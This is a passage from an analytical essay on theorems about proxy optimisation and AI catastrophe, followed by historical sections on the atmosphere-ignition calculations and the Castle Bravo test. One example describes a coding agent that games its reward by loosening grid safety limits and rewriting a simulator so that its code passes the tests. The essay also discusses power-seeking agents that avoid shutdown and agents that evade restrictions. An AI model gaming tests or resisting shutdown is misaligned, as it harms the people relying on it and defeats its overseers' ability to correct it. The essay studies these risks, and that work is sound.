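In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth reduces the model to two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy gives zero beauty and happiness of about 4.25, the solution to 2ˣ = 19.

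True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the agent starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2), so in the second case using the crude proxy is better than doing nothing. The table shows one possible path from (3, 3), on which the agent first uses up the spare resources and then trades beauty for happiness.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
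| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Things begin to get worse when happiness passes 3.58, and they are worse than at the start once it passes 4, but someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 to happiness.

If the omitted feature is the number of people alive, the theorem implies that optimizing the proxy leaves nobody alive. This falls short of proving Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, because a designer who can name survival as a feature can also put it in the proxy, and the theorem then no longer forces it to zero. Kovarik expects nearly every simple model to allow this fix. The theorem shows what happens to features the designer forgets or can't measure, but not whether people's lives depend on any of them.

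### How far value can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss is guaranteed and has no limit. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute brings less utility or takes more resources. They prove that the condition holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

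Neth's example satisfies compactness, but the agent that starts at (2, 2) does some good because beauty can't go below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, optimising the same proxy would lead to a true value of about −5.7 from either starting point. Neth therefore objects that compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy does harm, since it shows only what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough.

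He also thinks it is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. One could squash x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of any two states. The agent that starts at (3, 3) would still end in a lower-ranked state, but compactness would fail.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
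- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy never leads to the best feasible state. Under Actual Balance, it leads to a state worse than the status quo. In the two-feature example, Minimal Balance holds, since the best state has about 3.32 of each feature and a true value of 6.64. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), which matches the outcomes. Squashing affects neither condition, because Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

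These conditions fit the case of extinction better than compactness does. The number of living people can't fall below zero, so a theorem about arbitrarily low bounds is of little use here. But almost everyone would accept Actual Balance for human survival, because people are alive now and a world without them would be worse. The dispute is then over the model's other assumptions, which are that the goal omits survival, that keeping people alive uses resources the agent could spend elsewhere, and that the agent can reach the maximum of its proxy.

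Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run. The model does not specify how fast the agent moves, so the harm could arrive next year or never. The model also leaves out strategic interaction and most forms of uncertainty, and Neth notes that it is only a proxy for what it describes.

### Correcting the goal along the way

Disaster is no longer guaranteed if the person can intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps all omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard, because the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has specified.

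In the model, the person can also replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This helps only with further assumptions. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. The model therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up attributes omitted from the proxy only when that serves the proxy. The person then includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility per unit of cost. This guarantees an improvement close to the current state.

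In Neth's example of this correction, happiness and beauty are worth the same, but the resources needed for each grow exponentially, so the scarcer one always has the higher sensitivity. When happiness is at 3.58 and beauty is at 3, the person should switch the proxy to beauty. The robot then gives up some happiness to increase beauty, and if the person stops it in time, it ends near the best state, which has 3.32 of each.

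To do this, the person has to know how much beauty there is and what another unit would be worth. Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't measure these things. He prefers a looser strategy of optimising until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to find a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, which can still be hard to judge if the damage comes late or has some other cause.

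All these corrections also assume a robot that lets people correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to change the proxy, and that it must change the world slowly compared with human reactions. A4, the premise that restrictions fail against a powerful agent, contradicts the first condition. Because the model assumes that condition, it can't test A4.

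### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) limit how much the designer can communicate, so that the designer can't simply rule out every catastrophe. They accept that one can usually fix a particular failure once someone has identified it, but there may be too many possible failures to list.

In this model, an outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything that happens while a coding agent maintains a company's software. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, so the goal counts as consequentialist.

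Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two ignorant agents. The first follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people value, like a robot that falls over and lies there because its neural network is untrained. The best expected reward from such a policy is the contemporary value, V₀. The second is highly capable but maximises a reward function chosen without any information about people's values, so it rearranges the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. The best expected true reward from doing this is the primordial value, V̄. In the cases they have in mind, V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They place a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

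This definition doesn't mention deaths. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests, and the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

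In this model, mutual information measures how well the proxy captures people's values. It is the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer conveys the goal in a message of fixed length, the mutual information can't exceed the message's length. Each time a person picks the better of two answers, as in RLHF, they supply at most one bit.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information a safe proxy needs. If the agent's expected performance is at least V†, then

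I(true reward; proxy) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the arbitrary optimiser obtains. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, and measures how different the coins are. If V̄ and σ̄ are tiny, stumbling on a good outcome is rare and D is large. The quantity p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring an outcome about, averaged over possible environments. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the goal has to include a list of safe outcomes to try in turn. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, the agent needs to try about a thousand.

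The amount of information the proxy needs depends heavily on p, as an example with made-up numbers shows. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must then carry at least 9 billion bits. That is only about a gigabyte of data, but supplying it would take at least 9 billion pairwise choices, more than one from every person alive. If p is one in 10¹⁸, the proxy must carry more than a million terabytes.

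Marklund and colleagues reach similarly huge amounts by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The first assumption seems too pessimistic because, by their own analysis, D depends on the information needed to find any safe outcome, not to describe a particular one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes about 20 bits, however long its description is.

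The theorem has two further conditions. What people value must be independent of which distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about, and the true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. Under the second condition, knowing that one outcome is terrible wouldn't help predict the reward of an almost identical one. The rewards people actually assign to outcomes aren't independent in this way, and training would be hopeless if they were.

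They relax this condition by sorting outcomes into groups. Rewards are equal within a group and independent between groups, so the designer needs to specify only one value for each group. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that p may stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If so, generalising within groups barely helps. If instead a group contained a billion outcomes, each with an independent one in a billion chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable would be 63%, and 1/p would fall from a billion to about 1.6. Specifying a safe goal could therefore be practically impossible or fairly easy, depending on how strongly attainability is correlated within groups, which nobody has measured.

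The theorem also assumes a gap between V̄ and V₀. If a powerful agent with an arbitrary goal did nearly as well as one that fell over, V† would be close to the baseline, D would be close to zero and the theorem would require almost nothing. So the theorem assumes much of what A2 and A3 claim about the effects of pursuing a wrong goal. Its contribution is to A1, because it shows how imperfect a specification can be before those effects follow.

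The same model also has a safe region. Marklund and colleagues show that, however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than V₀. They limit the agent by penalising policies that stray too far from the best uninformed ones. The result requires only that some of those uninformed policies have a chance of turning out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a good setting exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

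Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial pipelines produce. They acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with frozen parameters, and that such systems don't explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective. The theorem covers perfect maximisers of a fixed goal, so how well it describes a trained and frozen model remains an open question.

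### Whether a tiny error is enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a designer could avoid these problems with a proxy that agrees with human values almost everywhere. The researchers in its model have very strong guarantees about what training achieves. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it takes expected human value to its minimum as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the optimisation method and starting distribution.

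In one finite model, training ensures that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a given share of states. If people regard no state as perfect, an agent whose values are wrong in just one state can still cause a catastrophe. An example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent could match human values for the three harmless settings and still give the crash the top score. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and a test would have to rule out an error in each.

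It is harder for a proxy to be catastrophic if people regard some states as perfect, because it must then be wrong about all of those states and about the worst state, as long as people assign at least three different values. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must make at least 101 errors.

In the continuous model, states are points in a bounded space, and training ensures that large disagreements between the agent and people are rare. But a catastrophic proxy always exists, however strict the limits on disagreement. To construct one, Cross and colleagues add a very thin spike to the human value function at its worst point, along with some smaller adjustments. Random sampling will probably miss the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will reach it.

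The damage from this kind of error depends on how hard the agent optimises. Suppose there are a million states, half worth 0.9 and half worth 0.1, plus one disaster worth 0 that the agent wrongly values at 1. A Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the probability of each state by e raised to the power k times the agent's value for it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A higher k means stronger optimisation. With k at zero, expected human value is 0.5. At k = 10 it is about 0.90, and the chance of disaster is around five in a million. At k = 131 the disaster is about as likely as not, and at k = 200 it is almost certain. The proxy therefore works very well until optimisation becomes extreme, so the safe range under Goldilocks' Law is wide in this case.

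Cross and colleagues also use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes to model an agent whose proxy objective includes all of them but weights them differently than people do. The frontier is the set of feasible states in which one attribute can rise only if another falls. When the set of feasible states is bounded, a proxy of this kind that pushes human value down to a given level exists exactly when some state on the frontier is that bad.

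In Neth's example, the worst points on the frontier have a true value of about 4.25. An agent that values beauty but gives happiness 20 times the weight ends up at one of them, with no beauty. Including a feature in the goal therefore doesn't guarantee that it survives. But an agent that gives happiness only twice the weight of beauty ends up with about 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. The total is 6.47 and the best possible is 6.64, so the loss is not catastrophic.

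The difference between those weights is the main weakness of the results as a guide to risk. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to find one. They say the spiked proxy isn't particularly natural and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the guarantee is strong. Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, and nobody knows which language matches a given training process.

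### Goals drawn at random

An older group of theorems does put a distribution on goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four co-authors, studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent collects rewards as it moves between states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper shows that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

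Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards for the four final states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is then optimal for three quarters of reward functions. If staying on led to 99 final states, the share would be 99%. Staying on is usually optimal because it gives the agent more final states to choose from, even if the agent doesn't value survival for its own sake. Kovarik and colleagues cite Turner's further conjecture that unaligned goals tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because they favour seeking power.

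Philosophers have criticized the step from these theorems to real systems. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow examines what rational agents would do if their desires were selected at random. He finds that they would have some biases, including towards choices that leave them more options later and towards preserving their own desires, but not all the tendencies that writers on AI risk have predicted. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

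In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals, so the claim may predict little. He thinks the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That case matters most to people who fear extinction, but it is also the least like the systems anyone has tested.

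A simpler problem is that developers don't draw goals at random. If training strongly favours goals for which accepting shutdown is optimal, we can't infer anything about the trained systems from the 99% figure.

### The models and the conditions

Kovarik and colleagues don't score any of these models against their conditions. The table does, using one fairly literal reading of the conditions. Its columns use their labels: accuracy as a design aim (NC0), human concepts that are not basic elements (NC1), a world that the agent can dismantle (NC2), outcomes that represent extinction (NC3), at least one of four features that let an agent get round restrictions (NC4), and strategies that experts can find and prove near-optimal (FS).

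| Model | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 | NC4 | FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, as revised by Neth | Partly | No, the things people value are the coordinates | Partly, features can fall but have no parts | Only if a feature stands for survival | No | Yes, in small cases |
| Marklund and colleagues | Partly | Yes, but only because outcomes have no described contents | Not represented | Only by labelling outcomes | Yes, through unknown dynamics (NC4.4) | Yes, in their toy case |
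| Cross and colleagues, finite and continuous | Partly | Yes, for the same reason | Not represented | Only by labelling states | No | Yes, in small cases |
| Cross and colleagues, attributes | Partly | No, the agent gets the attributes people value | Not represented | Only if an attribute stands for survival | No | Yes, in small cases |
| Turner and co-authors | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment | Not in small cases | Only by labelling states | Not in small cases | Yes, in small cases |

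Several of these verdicts are debatable. NC0 is especially hard to judge because it concerns what the modellers were trying to do. They all wanted to capture something about real AI systems, but none started from a particular part of the world and tried to describe it accurately. Marklund and colleagues' model meets NC4.4 because the designer sets the proxy without knowing how the environment works, but it contains no restrictions that the agent could get round.

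No model in the table contains a world whose parts an agent could take apart, and none of the small cases contains people who might object. Kovarik and colleagues suspected this pattern.

The last column needs qualifying, because the general theorems don't depend on solving the model. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem without working out the best policy, and it holds for any environment that meets its conditions, including ones far too complicated for experts to analyse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof likewise works for any number of attributes. By proving a theorem about a whole class of models, researchers can avoid having to choose between a model they can solve and one that is informative, but someone then has to check whether the real world belongs to that class.

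### Two ways to read the theorems

On one reading, the theorems show that researchers can formalise the danger. Sceptics who ask for a rigorous description of how a wrong goal leads to disaster now have several, each with explicit premises they can dispute one at a time.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training never produces exactly the specified goal, because the model can't represent every function, its data are finite, and the search for the best parameters stops before it finds them. The specification is also an imperfect version of what the developers want. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish harmless gaps from those that become disastrous under strong optimisation, or predict how much optimisation would make a gap disastrous. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems.

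Most of these theorems describe an agent that perfectly maximises the specified goal, and training may never produce one. An imperfect optimiser might stay in the region where the proxy still works, as at k = 10 in the million-state example, or it might pursue a goal that was neither specified nor intended. The theorems don't determine which is more likely. Cross and colleagues show that almost any gap leaves room for a disastrous proxy, but a typical gap might still be harmless.

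On the other reading, the theorems show only what follows if the world resembles the model, as with every theorem in applied mathematics. A proof is valid whether or not AI is dangerous, so its existence is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). It should change the mind of someone who already accepted the assumptions but hadn't noticed what they imply, while anyone else needs evidence that the assumptions hold.

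The second reading is closer to the truth, but it doesn't support the strongest form of the invisibility claim. Simple mathematics can represent a goal that omits something important and an optimiser that destroys what was omitted. A model can even derive that destruction from the designer's lack of information instead of assuming it. This weakens Kovarik's conjecture that such laws fail in every analysable environment of reasonable accuracy. A defender of the conjecture can still argue, perhaps rightly, that independent rewards or a bare list of attributes are too inaccurate, but the dispute is then about specific assumptions.

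Researchers could investigate some of those assumptions. They could study how often similar outcomes are attainable together, which would narrow the range for p in Marklund and colleagues' bound. They could also train many systems on the same imperfect goal and check whether the proxies those systems learn resemble spikes or mild errors in weighting, though only with systems weak enough to test safely. They would have much less to start from in investigating A4, because none of these models includes an agent that tries to escape its restrictions.

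## The fear of igniting the atmosphere and the Castle Bravo test

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them. Teller asked what would happen to the air around an exploding bomb. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but its heat might cause fusion, the joining of lighter nuclei, in the air. Fusion also releases energy, so if each patch of burning air heated the next enough to ignite it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

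Nobody could test whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere without running that risk, and nobody in the 1940s could simulate a nuclear fireball in detail. The physicists instead used a bounding argument, which sets a limit on a harm without modelling it in detail. To get a worst-case bound, they assumed dangerously high values for uncertain quantities and showed that the air still wouldn't burn.

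### What the physicists had calculated before Trinity

Bethe never took the idea seriously, and called it "absolute nonsense" in an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. But Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to discuss the idea with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. The Nautilus article dates the trip to July 1943, but Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which fits better with the date of the Berkeley meeting.

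Bethe estimated that the first bomb would reach neither the temperature nor the pressure needed for ignition. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, who wrote what Bethe remembered as "one or two very good papers" that settled it. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. The publicly available detailed account is report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Its reasoning probably resembles the earlier work, but it doesn't prove what anyone had calculated before the test.

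The main weakness before Trinity was a lack of data. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw the Trinity flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

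### Comparing the energy gained with the energy lost

A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared how fast a nitrogen nucleus in very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy to radiation.

They began with nitrogen as the fuel, because the other main nuclei in air, such as oxygen, are more stable and release comparatively little energy when they react. Two nitrogen-14 nuclei can fuse in several ways. They judged the most dangerous to be the reaction that produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They assumed that every fusion releases that much energy.

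Next they needed the cross section, which measures how likely two nuclei are to react, expressed as the area of an imaginary target. Without measurements, they used the geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres). This amounts to assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. In one version of the calculation they used this value at every energy, which ignores the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. In that version, each nitrogen nucleus gains on average

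0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond,

where T is the temperature of the nuclei in MeV. One MeV of temperature corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. To get 0.42, multiply the density of nitrogen in air (4 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic centimetre) by the cross section, by the average relative speed of the nuclei (about 5,900 km per second at 1 MeV) and by half of 17.7 MeV, since each fusion uses up two nuclei. At 10 MeV the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

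The burning region loses energy through its electrons. Hot nuclei collide with electrons and pass energy to them, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus emits X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the burning region. The electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei because they radiate energy quickly. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the temperature at which the electrons gain energy as fast as they radiate it, then used that temperature to calculate the rate of loss.

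The safety factor is the energy loss divided by the energy gain. It is very large at low temperatures and falls to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. A nucleus at that temperature would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and lose about 2.1. Since the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the air would cool however hot the bomb made it.

The authors deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure:

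| Uncertain point | Assumption in LA-602 | Why it favours ignition |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from each fusion | Always 17.7 MeV | Other likely outcomes release less |
| Chance of fusion | Nuclei that touch always fuse | Many real collisions don't end in fusion |
| Where the energy goes | It all heats the air where the fusion happened | Some particles carry energy out of the hot region |
| Other ways for the air to cool | Left out of the energy balance | Hot air also expands, for example, which cools it |

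They also looked for reactions that might add to the gain. An explosion over the sea would put steam, and therefore hydrogen, into the air, but the cross section for hydrogen reacting with nitrogen should be only about 1 barn. Neutrons and alpha particles from the first fusions could react with fresh nitrogen, but the measured cross sections reached only about an eighth of a barn.

Two nitrogen nuclei can merge completely into silicon-28, releasing about 27 MeV, which is more than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed. They set this reaction aside because it is rare and emits its energy as gamma rays, which can't sustain the burning. If every fusion had released 27 MeV into the air, the safety factor would have been about 1.04, barely enough to keep the air from burning.

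X-rays can't always escape. Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque, which kept the heat inside. LA-602 also covers this case. Trapped radiation absorbs enormous amounts of energy, because the energy it holds grows with the fourth power of the temperature. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused and none of the energy escaped, the standard radiation formula gives a final temperature of only about 17 million degrees. Nitrogen nuclei practically never fuse at that temperature. This limit doesn't depend on the unmeasured cross section.

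### Whether a bomb could heat enough air

A small hot region would stop burning even if fusion outpaced radiation, because the alpha particles produced by fusion would escape into cold air. They travel about 57 metres in air, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of roughly that radius. Heating it to 10 MeV takes about 23,000 megatons, where a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. Trinity released about 0.02 megatons, less than a millionth of that. LA-602 also assumes that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air, so Trinity fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

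Larger bombs weakened this part of the argument. If nitrogen fused into carbon and oxygen instead, the heavier products would stop sooner, and a hot sphere of 7 metres would be enough. Heating that sphere would take only about 45 megatons if it absorbed all the energy, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of 50 megatons. No real bomb could put all its energy into so little air, but the reaction's low energy release is a stronger protection. It releases only about 10.5 MeV, which raises the safety factor at the same temperature to about 2.7.

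Wiescher and Langanke read the abstract of LA-602 as leaving the danger open for more powerful bombs, but the longer passage in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* doesn't support that reading. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller go on to say that, even with bombs large enough to heat the required volume, a chain reaction in air would be impossible because electrons would lose further energy by colliding with particles of light (Compton scattering).

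### The caution at the end, and later checks

LA-602 is less confident in its last paragraphs than in its abstract. It describes a "distant possibility" that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. It also warns that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. It calls for more research because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

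The official history of Los Alamos, Hawkins, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History* (1961, written in 1946 and 1947), was firmer. As Nautilus quotes it, "science and common sense" assured that ignition was impossible, but it left open a "philosophic possibility" that some unknown process could destroy the Earth.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, wrote to Bethe before the underwater bomb tests of 1946. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that even the best human mind could imagine what might happen so far into new territory. In the same month, Bethe (1946) called the public's worry about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and set out to examine it in detail. Bethe sounded far more dismissive when he looked back decades later.

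Experiments later filled the largest gap. In the early 1950s, engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who used it, said that nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured cross sections were below the value in LA-602. Later measurements suggest that the true value never exceeds 1 barn, which would at least double the minimum safety factor, to 3.2. Real fireballs also heat the air to only a few million degrees, whereas 10 MeV corresponds to a temperature tens of thousands of times higher.

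In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more general analysis. They considered detonations in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter and those in which the matter is much hotter, and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain either kind. They calculated that an ocean with 20 times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could burn if ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. A calculation like this makes a bound more convincing because readers can see how far the real world is from the conditions for disaster.

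Wiescher and Langanke say that LA-602 missed a reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Weapons tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. LA-602 does consider neutrons that react with nitrogen, but only as a source of extra energy. The carbon-14 reaction releases about 0.6 MeV, far too little to affect ignition. The bound on ignition was therefore sound, but it set no limit on this kind of contamination.

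### The three-in-a-million threshold

In many retellings, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science reproduces the passage, where Buck also writes that the calculated chance was slightly below that threshold.

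This is weak evidence. Buck gave the threshold in her own paraphrase, 14 years after Trinity. Philip Ball observes in Nautilus that many of her quotations from Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview really took place. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley brought the number up again in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

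The surviving calculation also gives a reason to doubt the number, because it produces a ratio of two rates and no way to convert a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability. Any such probability would have to include the chance that the argument itself was wrong, which physicists tried to estimate only much later, in the dispute over particle colliders. Bethe's "simply impossible" also leaves out that chance. It is a fair verdict on the physics as understood by the 1970s, but too strong for July 1945, when nobody had measured the cross section.

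### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the first shot of Operation Castle. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, according to a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). A month after the test, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop wrote that the bomb should have yielded four to six megatons but yielded about fourteen (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*).

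The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The designers planned to make tritium during the explosion by using neutrons to split lithium-6 nuclei into tritium and helium. But only about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. They expected it to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes about a second to decay, long after the explosion is over.

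They left out another reaction:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

This reaction absorbs energy, so it needs a neutron of at least 2.8 MeV. The fusion of deuterium and tritium in the bomb supplied neutrons of about 14 MeV, which were fast enough. Each reaction made tritium and released a neutron, which could make more tritium from lithium-6. The extra tritium led to more fusion and more fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's crew died.

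With a crude worst-case estimate, the designers would have known that a yield of this size was possible. If they had counted all the lithium as fuel instead of 40% of it, their fuel estimate would have been 2.5 times as large, and scaling the yield in proportion would have raised the prediction from 6 megatons to 15. The exact match with the actual yield is luck, since a bomb's yield doesn't scale so simply.

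### What a worst-case bound has to cover

The ignition calculation and the Bravo prediction both depended on a list of reactions. Deliberately overestimating the listed reactions gives little protection against a missing one, unless the overestimate is large enough to cover both. For LA-602, the physicists had good reasons to trust their list. Air contains few elements, and physicists knew the masses of the nuclei well enough to calculate how much energy any combination could release, even when they didn't know how often it would react.

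The Bravo designers could also have calculated from the masses of the nuclei that a 14 MeV neutron can split lithium-7. But they were making a best estimate rather than a bound, so their error is not evidence against bounding arguments as a method. In a best estimate, it can seem reasonable to set a poorly known contribution close to zero. The error is still evidence that highly capable physicists at Los Alamos, where Konopinski and Teller had worked on ignition, could leave out a reaction that mattered.

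Whether an assumption is cautious also depends on which outcome people fear. Treating lithium-7 as inert was cautious if the worry was that the bomb would fizzle, but incautious for deciding how far away ships and islanders should be. People who reuse assumptions from a performance estimate in a safety argument can easily underestimate the danger.

The ignition case weakens the inference that a risk can't be assessed when the system is too complex to model. Nobody could model the fireball in full, yet a few pages of physics made the fear unreasonable by showing that energy losses exceeded energy production at every temperature, whatever the details of the explosion. Kovarik and Mattsson allow for such indirect arguments, which don't need a model with all the properties they list. The result was also informative because the safety factor could have come out below 1, whereas a model that can't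 represent a danger will show none even if it exists.

A similar bound on AI risk would require a quantity that every route to extinction depends on, as igniting the atmosphere depended on energy, and a reliable upper limit on how much of it an AI system could obtain. Nobody has a comparable inventory of the actions open to a highly capable agent, and premise A4.4 of the extinction argument, that such an agent would find something nobody foresaw, implies that any such inventory would be incomplete.

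## Black holes and strange matter at particle colliders

Particle colliders accelerate two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together head-on. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, later built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which mainly collides protons. Before each machine started, some people feared it would create an object that could consume the Earth.

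According to Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the alarm over strangelets seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned them while trying to calm fears about black holes. He called a disaster "not plausible", but questions spread through the media. Brookhaven then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

### Strangelets

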